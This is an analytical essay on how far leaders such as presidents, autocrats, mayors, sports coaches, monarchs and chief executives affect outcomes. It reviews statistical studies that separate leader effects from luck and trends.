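Leaders have to get results against opposition, so their records measure something closer to strategic skill than forecasts do. But it is hard to tell how much of a record is due to the leader.

### Why a good record proves little

It is hard to tell how much credit or blame leaders deserve for what happens while they are in charge, because tenures are short, trends may have begun before they took over, and leaders may be dismissed after bad luck. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) raises the question with two examples. The US economy grew by more than 6 percent a year in Harry Truman's second term, faster than under any other postwar president. Homicides in Chicago rose 70 percent between 2014 and 2018, when Rahm Emanuel was mayor.

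Suppose leaders' true contributions to annual growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, while luck moves growth by 5 points in a typical year. Both figures are realistic for the postwar world. Over a four-year term, the typical effect of luck on average annual growth falls to 5 / √4 = 2.5 points, so the reliability of a leader's growth record is 1.5² / (1.5² + 2.5²) = 0.26. A leader would need 11 years in office for reliability to reach 0.5.

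A different error is to credit leaders with trends that began before they took office. Employment in a booming city grows under every mayor, so each appears to be good at creating jobs. This is an example of serial correlation, the tendency of an outcome in one period to resemble the outcome in the previous one. Berry and Fowler assigned the mayors of large US cities to random stretches of their city's history. The mayors' averages still accounted for 61 percent of the variation in employment growth, even though the mayors had not been in office then.

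Removing leaders after bad results can make equally able leaders look unequal. In the *Supplementary Materials for Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler imagine leaders who have no influence on events. Voters remove them after a bad first term and otherwise give them a second and final term. If each term has an even chance of going well, every one-term leader has a bad record, while two-term leaders have good results in all of their first terms and half of their second terms, or 75 percent overall. A historian would conclude that the two-term leaders were better.

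### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office from illness or accident to separate the effect of leaders on economic growth from the effect of growth on leaders' survival. Neither voters nor plotters choose when these deaths happen. In their data on national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, 105 leaders died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, because a bad economy might provoke one. Heart disease was the most common cause of the other 77 deaths, and the accidents included a drowning and a fall from a horse. They had enough data to compare growth before and after 57 of these deaths.

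Their main test has four steps:

1. Calculate average growth in the five years before the death and in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death.
2. Square the difference between the two averages.
3. Divide by the squared difference that the country's ordinary ups and downs would produce.
4. Average the resulting ratios over all 57 deaths.

If leaders make no difference, the average ratio should be about 1. It was 1.31. The size of the leader effect follows from a short calculation. If annual growth has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. If leaders' contributions have a standard deviation of *s*, and successive leaders are unrelated in quality, replacing one with another adds 2*s*². The ratio is therefore:

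ratio = 1 + 5*s*² / σ²

With σ at 6 percentage points, *s* is about 1.5 points of growth a year. After ten years, a country whose leader is one standard deviation above average would be about 16 percent richer than it would be under an average leader.

The evidence that the ratio exceeds 1 is moderate. Its P value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if leaders made no difference, was 0.057. A second test, which ranked the change at each death among the changes at other dates in the same country, gave a P value of 0.017. When Jones and Olken repeated the analysis as if each death had happened five years earlier, the effect disappeared. Growth also did not predict when leaders would die.

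Autocrats accounted for the effect. Across 29 deaths of autocrats the ratio was 1.62 (P = 0.019), which implies a standard deviation of 2.1 points a year. Across 22 deaths of democratic leaders it was 1.00, the ratio expected by chance. The effect was clearest for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, and Jones and Olken could not detect it for 15 who ruled with them. Mao Zedong's death is one of the more dramatic cases. Chinese growth averaged 1.7 percent a year before it and 5.9 percent after.

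Berry and Fowler object that a sudden death may disrupt a government whoever takes over. In their simulations, fairly small disruptions produced false leader effects in a test of this kind. However, their simulated test compared single years and included the year of the transition, which Jones and Olken left out. When Jones and Olken also left out the next two years, the result for autocrats remained significant (P = 0.028 on the main test), but the result for all leaders together was less robust, with the P value on the ranking test rising from 0.017 to 0.17. Growth also rose slightly on average after autocrats died, which is hard to explain by disruption.

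### Estimating each leader's contribution

The deaths show that some leaders matter without showing which ones. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate the contribution of every national leader since 1950, using a method that education researchers developed to rate teachers by their pupils' test scores. They first subtract the average growth of the region in the same year, so that no leader gets credit for a worldwide boom. They then treat what remains as the sum of three parts:

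growth = leader's contribution + country's usual tendency + luck

A leader's average growth contains all three. To isolate the first part, they calculate:

estimated contribution = *a* × (average under this leader − *b* × average under the country's other leaders)

Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. The value of *b* is higher when the other leaders' records are a good guide to the country's usual tendency. The value of *a* is a reliability:

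*a* = variance of leaders' contributions / (variance of leaders' contributions + variance of the country's tendency that *b* fails to remove + variance of luck / years in office)

In their data, the standard deviations are 1.33 points for leaders, 0.65 for countries and 4.58 for luck. For example, a president might serve five years in a country with 45 years of data under eight other leaders, with growth 4 points above the regional average under this president and 1 point above it under the others. Then *b* is about 0.38 and *a* about 0.28, so the president's estimated contribution is 0.28 × (4 − 0.38) ≈ 1.0 point a year. The 95 percent interval is about −1.2 to 3.2, so a president with this record might still have harmed growth. If the same record covered 20 of the 50 years, the estimate would be about 2.1, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.8.

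In simulations where each leader's true contribution to growth was known, estimating it from average growth gave a typical error of 3.2 points. Assuming that all leaders were identical gave an error of 1.5 points, and the weighted method gave 1.3. Using the raw average was therefore less accurate than ignoring the growth record, and even the weighted method was only slightly more accurate than ignoring it.

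Easterly and Pennings estimated how much 646 real leaders who served at least three years contributed to economic growth, and could not distinguish 602 of the estimates from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the highest estimate among the other 44, at 3.25 percentage points a year. Deng Xiaoping was not in that group, because Chinese growth was erratic and was also high under most other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon had significantly negative estimates, partly because the method compares the United States with Europe, which was growing fast at the time.

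The Japanese results suggest that some of the 44 exceptions are errors. Nobusuke Kishi, Hayato Ikeda and Eisaku Sato governed one after another from 1957 to 1972, and they rank fourth, second and fifth in the world for growth. Three of the world's five best leaders are unlikely to have held the same office in a row. More probably, each got credit for a boom that lasted longer than any of their terms. The model treats a country's tendency to grow as fixed for the whole period, so it can attribute a long boom to the leaders who held office during it. Junichiro Koizumi, who took office in 2001, ranks among the worst, partly because his years are compared with the boom.

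### Shuffling leaders' terms

Berry and Fowler designed a test that allows for such trends. It uses all leaders, not just those who died, and requires only the dates when they served. The steps are:

1. Calculate the average outcome under each leader, and record how much of the variation these averages account for. This share is the fit, or r².
2. Shuffle the order of leaders within each country, city, firm or team, keeping each term whole and its length unchanged.
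3. Calculate the fit again, as if the leaders had served in the shuffled order.
4. Repeat many times. The P value is the share of shuffled orders that fit better than the real one.

Each leader's average always fits some noise, and it also reflects booms and slumps. Both problems raise the fit in shuffled data as much as in real data. But if leaders matter, outcomes should shift when leaders actually changed, so the real order of leaders should fit better than most shuffled orders.

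In the simplest example, a country grows by 3, 4 and 8 percent over three periods, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. The only other possible order of the leaders puts B first.

| Order | Average under A | Average under B | Sum of squared errors | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B (real) | 3.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| B, A, A (shuffled) | 6 | 3 | 8 | 0.43 |

The real order fits better, as it should if B was the better leader. But with only two possible orders, the real one would fit better half the time by luck, so this country alone can't rule out luck. If the real order fitted better in all of ten such countries, luck would be a poor explanation, because the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,024.

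The test depends on leaders serving terms of different lengths. If A and B had each served two periods out of four, swapping them would leave the same periods grouped together, and the fit would not change. Researchers must also decide when a leader's influence begins and ends. Berry and Fowler count only the years in office, so a leader gets no credit for reforms that produce results only under a successor.

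They checked the test on simulated data in which leaders had no effect. When results were even modestly correlated over time, a standard statistical test found leader effects far too often, but the shuffling test did not. Dismissals after bad results could still mislead the shuffling test in either direction, so they also simulated leaders who made no difference but lost office after bad results as often as real leaders do. At a 5 percent threshold, the shuffling test should give false alarms 5 percent of the time, and it gave them between 3 and 8.5 percent of the time.

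According to Berry and Fowler's simulations, the test does not reliably detect leader effects that account for 5 percent of the variation in an outcome, but it usually detects effects of 15 percent and almost always detects effects of 25 percent. It has less statistical power for mayors and for professional basketball and hockey coaches than for the other groups.

### Presidents, governors, mayors and chief executives

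For world leaders, Berry and Fowler used growth data from 1876 to 2010. The fit was 0.275 in the real order and averaged 0.244 in shuffled orders, and only 3 of 1,000 shuffled orders fitted better than the real one. To estimate the effect size, they simulated leader effects of known sizes and looked for the size that produced the same gap between the real and shuffled fits. The last column gives this size as a share of the variation within countries or states.

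| Leaders | Outcome | Real fit | Shuffled fit | P | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All world leaders | Economic growth | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.003 | 24% |
| Countries always autocratic | Economic growth | 0.176 | 0.149 | 0.053 | 23% |
| Countries that changed regime | Economic growth | 0.278 | 0.240 | 0.006 | 26% |
| Countries always democratic | Economic growth | 0.389 | 0.391 | 0.506 | 0% |
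| US governors | Income | 0.166 | 0.154 | 0.239 | 16% |
| US governors | Employment | 0.450 | 0.501 | 0.998 | 0% |
| US governors | State revenue | 0.432 | 0.152 | <0.001 | 30% |
| US governors | State spending | 0.206 | 0.186 | 0.069 | 20% |
| US governors | Federal aid | 0.135 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 18% |
| US governors | Property crime | 0.182 | 0.166 | 0.038 | 18% |
| US governors | Violent crime | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.084 | 18% |

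The implied shares are probably too high. Berry and Fowler calculate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which matches Jones and Olken's estimate. Growth within countries has a standard deviation of 6.0 points, so leader effects of that size would account for only 6 percent of the variation (1.5² / 6.0²). A share of 24 percent would require effects of about 2.9 points. The error may come from the simulations. Berry and Fowler describe multiplying the simulated leader effects by one-ninth to make leaders account for a tenth of the variation, but the correct multiplier is one-third. If they ran the simulations as described, the 24 percent share should be about 9 percent, the 30 percent share should be about 16 percent, and the test is more sensitive than they state. Easterly and Pennings's figures imply a share of about 8 percent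 for world leaders. The P values do not depend on these simulations.

Governors seem to affect what they directly control. The evidence is strongest for state revenue and weaker for federal aid and property crime, and it changes little when Berry and Fowler remove the average difference between Democrats and Republicans. They found no sign that governors affect income or employment. The employment result is strange because the real order of governors fitted the data worse than 99.8 percent of shuffled orders. By chance, that would happen about once in 500 tests, so something about governors' terms may violate the test's assumptions.

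Mayors had no detectable effect on any of six outcomes: income, employment, the number of city employees, their pay, property crime and violent crime (p values from 0.43 to 0.83). For employment, the fit was 0.608 with the real data and 0.606 with shuffled data, so almost all of the mayors' apparent influence came from trends and noise. Results were similar in cities that give the mayor more independent authority. But the data covered only 70 cities, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

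The data on chief executives covered nearly 600 large US companies from 1970 onwards, which gave the test more power than it had for world leaders. Only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash a company holds, passed the usual threshold of 0.05 (P = 0.030). Overhead spending came close (P = 0.060), and a measure of how easily the company can pay its interest was next (P = 0.129). The other six, including cash flow, investment and two measures of return on assets, had P values above 0.4. If chief executives had no effect, at least one of nine independent tests would still pass by luck 37 percent of the time. Most earlier research reported that chief executives have large effects, but according to Berry and Fowler it did not allow for serial correlation.

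### Do democratic leaders differ?

Jones and Olken found that leaders affect growth outside stable democracies but found no effect within them, and so did Berry and Fowler. Easterly and Pennings disagree, but less than Berry and Fowler suggest. In their 2020 paper, leaders' contributions to growth have a standard deviation of 1.35 points in autocracies (including countries that changed regime) and 1.04 in established democracies, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Berry and Fowler describe them as finding at least as much variation among democratic leaders as among autocrats, which fits an earlier draft in which they wrote that leader effects "can vary just as much in democracies as autocracies".

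Luck also varies less in democracies, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points compared with 5.0 in autocracies. On these figures, leaders account for about 13 percent of the variation in annual growth in democracies and about 7 percent in autocracies. Because luck varies less, individual democratic leaders are easier to assess. They made up 27 percent of the leaders studied but 36 percent of those whose contributions stood out. In the version that Easterly and Pennings published in 2025, leaders of non-democracies are "not much more likely" to stand out than democratic ones.

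The shuffling test is more convincing on this point. Easterly and Pennings estimate how much leaders' effects on growth vary by measuring how much more similar growth is in two years under the same leader than in two years under different leaders. But two years under the same leader are also usually closer together in time, and good years tend to cluster. This serial correlation can look like a leader effect, and Berry and Fowler found more serial correlation in democracies than in their other country groups. The evidence doesn't rule out a small effect of democratic leaders on growth, but nobody has clearly detected one.

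### Coaches

Sport allows a fairer test than government does, because teams play many games under the same rules and nearly all coaches want to win. Berry and Fowler adjusted each team's results for the quality of its opponents and for home advantage, then applied the shuffling test to six American competitions, with data going back as far as 1871. The table shows the share of variation within teams that they attribute to coaches.

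| Competition | Points or runs scored | Points or runs allowed | Margin of victory | Wins | P for wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major League Baseball | 18% | 28% | 27% | 25% | <0.001 |
| National Football League (NFL) | 19% | 25% | 25% | 21% | 0.015 |
| College football | 26% | 30% | 29% | 26% | <0.001 |
| National Basketball Association | 30% | 28% | 30% | 30% | <0.001 |
| College basketball | 30% | 30% | 27% | 25% | <0.001 |
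| National Hockey League | 23% | 30% | 29% | 26% | 0.004 |

The largest effect Berry and Fowler simulated was 30 percent, so that figure is a ceiling. *How Much Do Coaches Matter* attributes 20 to 30 percent of the variation in a team's success to its coach. If the simulations contain the error described above, the range is closer to 6 to 16 percent. Coaches differ under either estimate, since every result in the table except scoring in baseball and the NFL passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, most of them easily, and those two narrowly missed it. Teams fire losing coaches much more readily than countries remove leaders after slow growth, but the resulting bias is too small to explain such low P values.

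Baseball managers affect runs allowed more than runs scored, perhaps because deciding when to replace a tired pitcher takes more judgment than choosing the best hitters. NFL coaches differ in how often their teams fumble and commit penalties, but hardly at all in how often they pass instead of running. Berry and Fowler also tested whether baseball managers save their best pitchers for close games instead of using them in games that are already decided. They found little evidence that some managers are better than others at this, the most strategic of the skills they examined.

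We can know that coaches differ in skill without knowing which ones are good. Berry and Fowler simulated NFL histories in which all coaches were equally good, with realistic serial correlation and firing, and checked how often the best record in a simulated league matched the best real one. They compared best records because people single out coaches for study when their records are outstanding. Adam Walsh had the best first season, in 1945, but some coach did as well in 62 percent of the simulated leagues. George Seifert had the best first two seasons, and some coach beat them in 57 percent. Seifert went on to win consistently with that team but did badly with his next one.

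Using only the first four seasons of each career, Berry and Fowler could not show that any NFL coach was better than average. With five seasons, they could for Paul Brown, who had the best record at that stage (P = 0.008). Bill Belichick's record is even harder to explain by luck. Over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots, up to 2016, his teams won 18 percentage points more of their games than expected. Only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a coach with a record that good over that many seasons.

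The simulation rules out luck but doesn't prove that coaching was responsible. Berry and Fowler adjusted for opponents but not for a team's own players, and the quarterback Tom Brady played for the Patriots in all 17 of those seasons. Choosing and keeping players is part of a successful coach's job, but some of the credit belongs to the players and other staff.

A football coach also has a far more informative record than a president. Five seasons contain dozens of games, and the coach has the same aim in each, while a four-year presidency yields four annual growth figures. If four seasons are too few to identify the best coach in NFL history, one term is very unlikely to be enough to identify a great president.

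### European monarchs

Modern leaders have all passed some kind of selection and can lose their jobs over bad results. Hereditary monarchs inherited the throne regardless of their ability or how the state was doing. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) used this form of succession in *History's Masters* to study 399 monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800.

"History's Masters" graded each ruler's cognitive ability from historical records, building on a list of reigns that Woods compiled in 1913. States did much better under more able rulers. But historians may describe a king as clever because the kingdom prospered, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence that ability helped. Hereditary succession doesn't solve this problem, because it affects who takes the throne and not how historians later judge them.

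Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding as a source of differences in ability that did not depend on historians' judgments. Royal families had intermarried for centuries, so some heirs' parents were much more closely related than their recent family tree suggests. More inbred rulers were less able on average, so the researchers could estimate the effect of ability by comparing how states did under more and less inbred rulers. As a hypothetical example, if a certain amount of inbreeding lowered ability by 0.5 standard deviations and state performance by 0.2, a full standard deviation of ability would raise performance by 0.4. The calculation assumes that inbreeding affected the state only through the ruler's ability. This is open to doubt, since marriages between cousins were also political alliances, and inbred rulers may have been sicker or left fewer heirs.

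By this method, rulers' ability had a sizeable effect on how well states performed and whether their borders expanded. The effect disappeared where parliaments checked the monarch's power.

Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, got a different result when they applied the shuffling test to pre-modern rulers. They found that European monarchs and ministers had no substantial effect on economic growth, but that Roman emperors affected the empire's borders, especially in defence. The two studies are compatible if rulers influenced territory more than growth. The shuffling test also doesn't use information about rulers' ability, so it may miss effects that a measure of ability would reveal.

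The study of monarchs is the best evidence here that a leader's ability, and not just a change of leader, affects how well a state does. But it measures cognitive ability as reflected in historical records, so it can't show that strategic skill is anything more than general intelligence.

### Selection and priorities

Berry and Fowler found little sign of differences among democratic leaders or chief executives. They suggest that elections and careful hiring may select only equally good candidates, in which case the job could still matter a great deal.

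Constraints on power are another possible reason. Kings who faced a parliament had still inherited the throne, so better selection is unlikely to explain why their ability stopped mattering. The parliament's power is a more natural explanation. Modern democracies both constrain and select their leaders, so we can't tell from the growth data how much each contributes.

Differences in leaders' results may reflect different goals rather than different skill. Berry and Fowler attribute governors' effects on public finance to "abilities or appetites", since a governor who raises little revenue may have promised low taxes. The distinction is clearer in college basketball, where coaches affect points scored and points allowed more than the margin of victory, because some prefer a fast game in which both teams score more. A researcher who looked only at points scored would mistake this preference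 for skill.

Growth is a fair measure of strategic skill only for leaders who put growth first. Mobutu Sese Seko is tenth from the bottom of Easterly and Pennings's ranking, and they estimate that he reduced Congo's growth by 2 percentage points a year. But he also stayed in power for more than three decades, which may have been his goal.

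## How much chief executives affect their firms

Nearly all companies want profits and report them every year, so chief executives are easier to compare than heads of government. Berry and Fowler's shuffling test found differences among coaches and autocrats but little sign of any among chief executives. Most management researchers use a different method, which is largely why they believe that chief executives matter a great deal.

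### Dividing up the variation in profits

Variance decomposition divides the variation in an outcome into shares for year, industry, organization and leader. Lieberson and O'Connor first applied it to chief executives in 1972. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect the return on assets (profit as a percentage of the value of what a company owns) of many companies over many years. Then they:

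1. Give each calendar year its own average, and record how much of the variation in returns these averages account for.
2. Add an adjustment for each industry, and credit industries with the increase in the share accounted for.
3. Add an adjustment for each company, and credit companies with the next increase.
4. Add an adjustment for each chief executive, and credit chief executives with the last increase.

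Crossland and Hambrick's results from 2007 are typical:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Year | 3.6% |
| Industry | 11.8% |
| Company | 19.1% |
| Chief executive | 13.4% |
| Unexplained | 52.1% |

Quigley and Graffin give the unexplained share as 47.9 percent, but that is the sum of the other four.

The 13.4 percent is the share of the differences in firms' performance attributed to chief executives, not the share of profits they produce. It counts differences for better and for worse, so Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, warn that a larger share does not mean better chief executives.

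The order of the steps matters because a company's record is largely that of the people who ran it. When Quigley and Graffin entered chief executives first in their own data, the share attributed to them rose from 18.0 to 52.8 percent. The usual order is conservative in one respect, because it attributes any success a company's leaders had in common to the company.

### Fitza's random numbers

In 2014 Markus Fitza tested how much of the variation in company returns an analysis would attribute to chief executives if they made no difference. With real returns, the analysis attributed 17.7 percent to them. Fitza then replaced the returns with random numbers, kept the same years, industries, companies and chief executives, and ran the analysis again. Over 100 trials, it attributed an average of 13.3 percent of the variation in the random numbers to chief executives. Fitza concluded that the chief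 executive effect that could clearly be distinguished from chance was only 3.9 to 5.0 percent of the variation in real returns.

Random numbers produce such a large share because every added adjustment fits some noise. An executive who served for one year is the extreme case, since a single adjustment fits that year perfectly. In general, the share that chance produces is the number of adjustments added, divided by one less than the number of observations. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies over 20,348 company-years, so chance should produce:

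(3,627 − 1,399) / 20,347 = 11.0%

They found that figure when they repeated Fitza's experiment without executives who had served only one year. Including those executives raised the figure to about 13 percent.

But subtracting this figure from the result for real returns would remove too much, because noise makes up only about 54 percent of the variation in real returns, compared with all of it in random numbers. The adjustments for chief executives should therefore absorb about 0.11 × 0.54, or 6 percentage points, by chance. This would leave 12 of the 18 points that Quigley and Graffin found. Adjusted R², a standard statistic that makes a similar correction by penalizing each adjustment, gave 13.0 percent for real returns and 0.0 percent for random numbers.

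Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model. They assumed that chief executives' contributions follow a bell curve and estimated how wide the curve is, rather than fitting a separate adjustment for each executive. With this method, chance no longer inflates the result and the order of the steps doesn't matter.

| Analysis | Share with real returns | Share with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, unadjusted | 17.7% | 13.3% |
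| Quigley and Graffin, unadjusted | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel | 21.8% | 0.1% |

If the multilevel estimate is right, chief executives' contributions to return on assets have a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. The average return in the sample was 4.6 percent, so the effect would be very large.

### Luck that lasts for years

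Both corrections work on Fitza's random numbers because each year's number is independent of the last, but a real company's luck often lasts more than a year. Quigley and Graffin give the examples of a chief executive who launches a product that a predecessor developed, and of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches at General Motors. They acknowledge that their methods attribute the effects of such events to the current chief executive.

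Serial correlation of this kind can make chief executives appear to have a large effect when they have none. Suppose that two executives with no influence on returns run a company one after the other for five years each, and that half of each year's luck carries over to the next. Returns in two years under the same executive will have an average correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.08 for two years under different executives, because years under the same executive are closer together. A multilevel model would estimate the chief executive effect from this difference as 23 percent of the variation, slightly more than the 21.8 percent estimated from the real data.

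Quigley and Graffin reply that luck should cancel out over many chief executives, because it hides distinctive performance as often as it creates it. This is wrong for a measure of spread, because luck makes executives' records more spread out even though it hides some people's skill. If skill has a standard deviation of 3 points and lasting luck has one of 4, and the two are unrelated, the records will have a standard deviation of 5 (√(3² + 4²)).

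Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, made more realistic assumptions about how chance affects performance and found that the effect of chief executives was almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method he used. Quigley and Graffin were right that Fitza's original method subtracted too much, but their own methods don't solve the larger problem of separating the effect of chief executives from chance.

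Larger estimates from similar methods have the same weakness. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) estimated that chief executives accounted for 22.9 percent of the variation in returns among US companies from 1990 to 2009, and found that this share had grown over six decades. Quigley, Chirico and Baù compared 1,501 large private companies in Sweden with 178 public ones and found a larger effect in the private companies. Chief executives may have more freedom in private companies, but the result could also occur if luck lasts longer there.

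### When the chief executive is absent

Economists have tried to avoid these problems by studying events that remove or distract a chief executive for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used hospital stays. They matched Denmark's national hospital records with the names of chief executives, which Danish companies must report. An early version of the study covered 8,798 companies from 1995 to 2007. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital, but the stays of other senior executives had no similar effect. The effect was larger in growing companies, family-controlled companies and companies with younger chief executives.

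In earlier work, Bennedsen and colleagues (2007) studied deaths in chief executives' families. The deaths of children and spouses affected companies most, and the deaths of mothers-in-law least. Distraction is a plausible explanation, since the deaths that probably upset executives most also did the most damage.

These are good reasons to believe that a company suffers without its chief executive's full attention, but they aren't evidence that some chief executives are better than others, because the same person holds the job before, during and after the hospital stay. Even if all chief executives were equally able, their absence would still hurt their companies.

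Average losses after a chief executive's death are similarly ambiguous. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) reviews several studies that found such losses. Profitability, investment and growth fell after deaths at Danish companies, most of them private, and the deaths of entrepreneurs badly damaged start-ups in Norway and the United States. In Italy, executives' deaths did similar harm only where the local labor market was thin. The Italian result suggests that much of the loss comes from difficulty finding a replacement, which can hurt a firm even if the replacement is just as good.

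### Managers who changed firms

Executives might also differ in style, meaning that they make different choices in similar circumstances. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, looked for styles that executives carry from one company to another. They followed slightly over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large US companies, about 600 companies in all, between 1969 and 1999. Their model was:

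outcome = year + company + company's current circumstances + manager + noise

A manager's influence is hard to separate from the company's own characteristics unless the manager changes companies and shows the same habits at both. Bertrand and Schoar measured how much adding individual managers improved their model's fit. The table gives the adjusted R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Outcome | Without managers | With chief executives | With finance chiefs and other top managers too |
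|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Operating cash flow (share of assets) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Overhead spending (share of sales) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Number of acquisitions | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Debt | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Managers at the 75th percentile appeared to raise return on assets by about 3 percentage points, and those at the 25th appeared to lower it by about 3. The average return on assets in the sample was 16 percent. Part of the spread between managers is estimation error.

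Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether the same differences reappeared when managers changed companies. Each point of return on assets above expectations at a manager's first company was associated with 0.31 points above expectations at the second. When they repeated the test as if managers had joined the second company three years earlier than they did, the figure fell to 0.02, so the second company's returns did not already resemble the first's before the manager came. Some habits seemed to persist more strongly (0.74 for cash holdings), and others hardly at all (0.05 for investment).

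Later work has seriously weakened these results. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate them and generally found weaker effects. They then randomized managers' spells at companies, so that any "style" they found had to be spurious. The effects in the randomized data were generally as strong as those in the real data. One likely reason is that luck can persist over time, as it was when Berry and Fowler assigned mayors to random stretches of their cities' history.

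If chief executives impose their own styles, a company's policies should shift unusually far, in either direction, when one chief executive dies or leaves for another outside reason and a new one takes over. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Fee, Hadlock and Pierce found no such shifts after these departures, including 109 deaths, in a large panel of US companies. Their 2011 summary of an earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. It also reported no significant abnormal change in profitability, growth, investment or debt after deaths, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirements.

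Policies did change more than usual after other departures, such as dismissals, and the changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues suggest that boards anticipate the effect of a style when they choose a new chief executive. For example, boards that want to expand may hire someone known for acquisitions, and each firm that person joins will then make acquisitions even if its board made the strategic decision. Fee and colleagues conclude that managers do not carry styles from one employer to the next. Bertrand and Schoar had acknowledged that companies don't hire executives at random and that their study did not estimate a causal effect.

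So executives may well differ in style, but the evidence that they keep the same style in different companies is weak.

### Are some chief executives better than others?

Even if style doesn't matter, a company might do better under one chief executive than under another. Jenter and colleagues studied 449 chief executives of US public companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. They excluded suicides because poor performance might have caused them. They focused on 152 sudden deaths because investors can't anticipate them and the share price reacts within days.

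On average, share prices fell by an insignificant 1.0 percent relative to the market over the four days around the announcement. But the average conceals large movements in both directions:

| | Worst tenth of cases | Best tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary four-day period | −6.1% or worse | +6.4% or better |
| Around a sudden death | −13% or worse | +11% or better |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much chief executives differ. If returns follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 4.9 percent in an ordinary period and 9.4 percent around a death, so the death accounts for a standard deviation of about 8 percent (√(9.4² − 4.9²)). If investors don't yet know who the successor will be, the reaction depends mainly on how the dead executive compared with a typical replacement. In that case, a chief executive one standard deviation above average adds about 8 percent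 to the company's share value compared with an average one. If investors already know the successor, that person's quality adds to the variation, and the figure is nearer 6 percent. Both estimates are probably too high for ability alone, because the reactions also include the cost of the transition and any change in pay.

Investors seem to have judged these deaths fairly well. Over the next two years, return on assets fell at the companies with the worst share price reactions and rose at those with the best. Within three years, the failure rate was 14.2 percentage points higher among companies in the bottom third of share price reactions than among those in the top third, after adjusting for similar companies (P = 0.06). Average return on assets hardly changed after sudden deaths, but individual companies' returns moved 1.3 percentage points more, up or down, than those of similar companies.

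Disruption could explain the losses, but it can't easily explain why some companies gained value. In a perfectly efficient market for executives, a chief executive's death would never raise a company's value, because the board would already have hired the best available person. Jenter and colleagues conclude that many companies had the wrong chief executive or overpaid the right one.

One reason for caution is that performance did not become unusually dispersed after the 297 deaths that followed an illness, although these also replaced one chief executive with another. If lasting differences in ability were large, one might expect to see them there too, though some companies may have already changed during the illness or used the time to prepare. The difference in results between sudden deaths and deaths after illness also helps explain the disagreement with Fee and colleagues, who analysed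 the two together.

The other problem is that a good chief executive may not stay good. Share prices fell by an average of 5.9 percent when a founder under 59 died suddenly, and rose by an average of 7.0 percent when the founder was over 65. These were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone's ability declined. But it is consistent with executives suiting their companies for a time and then staying too long, and Jenter and colleagues interpret the variation mainly as differences in how well executives match their companies. A good match is not a general trait, because the same person might be a poor match at another company.

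*CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) uses a much larger sample, covering all Hungarian companies and their chief executives from 1992 to 2022. It also corrects for the noise in short records. Researchers have only a few years of results from each chief executive to judge whether a new one is better than the last, so if a company is lucky after a change of leader, the change will seem to have improved performance. To measure this error, the study adds fake changes of leader, at random dates, in companies where the leader stayed. Any apparent improvement after a fake change must be noise. If, for instance, performance seemed to rise by 10 percent when a better leader took over and by 7 percent after comparable fake changes, the real effect would be 3 percent.

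By this method, replacing a chief executive with a better one raises a company's performance by 3 percent, and with a worse one lowers it by 2 percent. Changes of chief executive account for 30 percent of the growth in the variance of productivity during companies' first ten years. This is the most convincing evidence here that some chief executives are better than others for the same company, though the effect is modest. Most companies are small, so the figures may not apply to the heads of large corporations.

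A study by Betzer, Lee and colleagues bears more directly on general ability. It examined 164 sudden deaths of executives and 345 other departures unrelated to performance. It rated the departing executives on a "general ability index", which is based on how varied a person's career has been rather than on a test. Share prices reacted worse when the departing executive had a higher rating, especially if it was higher than the successor's. Varied experience may make people better at running companies, but the index may also partly measure abilities that several employers had already noticed when they hired these people for different jobs.

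### Strategy, operations, hiring and incentives

None of these effects measures strategic skill, because return on assets rises whether a chief executive outmanoeuvres a competitor, cuts waste, hires a good head of sales or works harder.

The Hungarian study comes closest to separating strategy from operations. In its model, a company's owners make the strategic decisions and its chief executive makes the operational ones, so the 3 and 2 percent are meant to measure how well executives run the business, not how well they choose its strategy. This assumption is reasonable for a small company with an active owner, but less so for a large corporation with thousands of shareholders, where the chief executive usually proposes the strategy.

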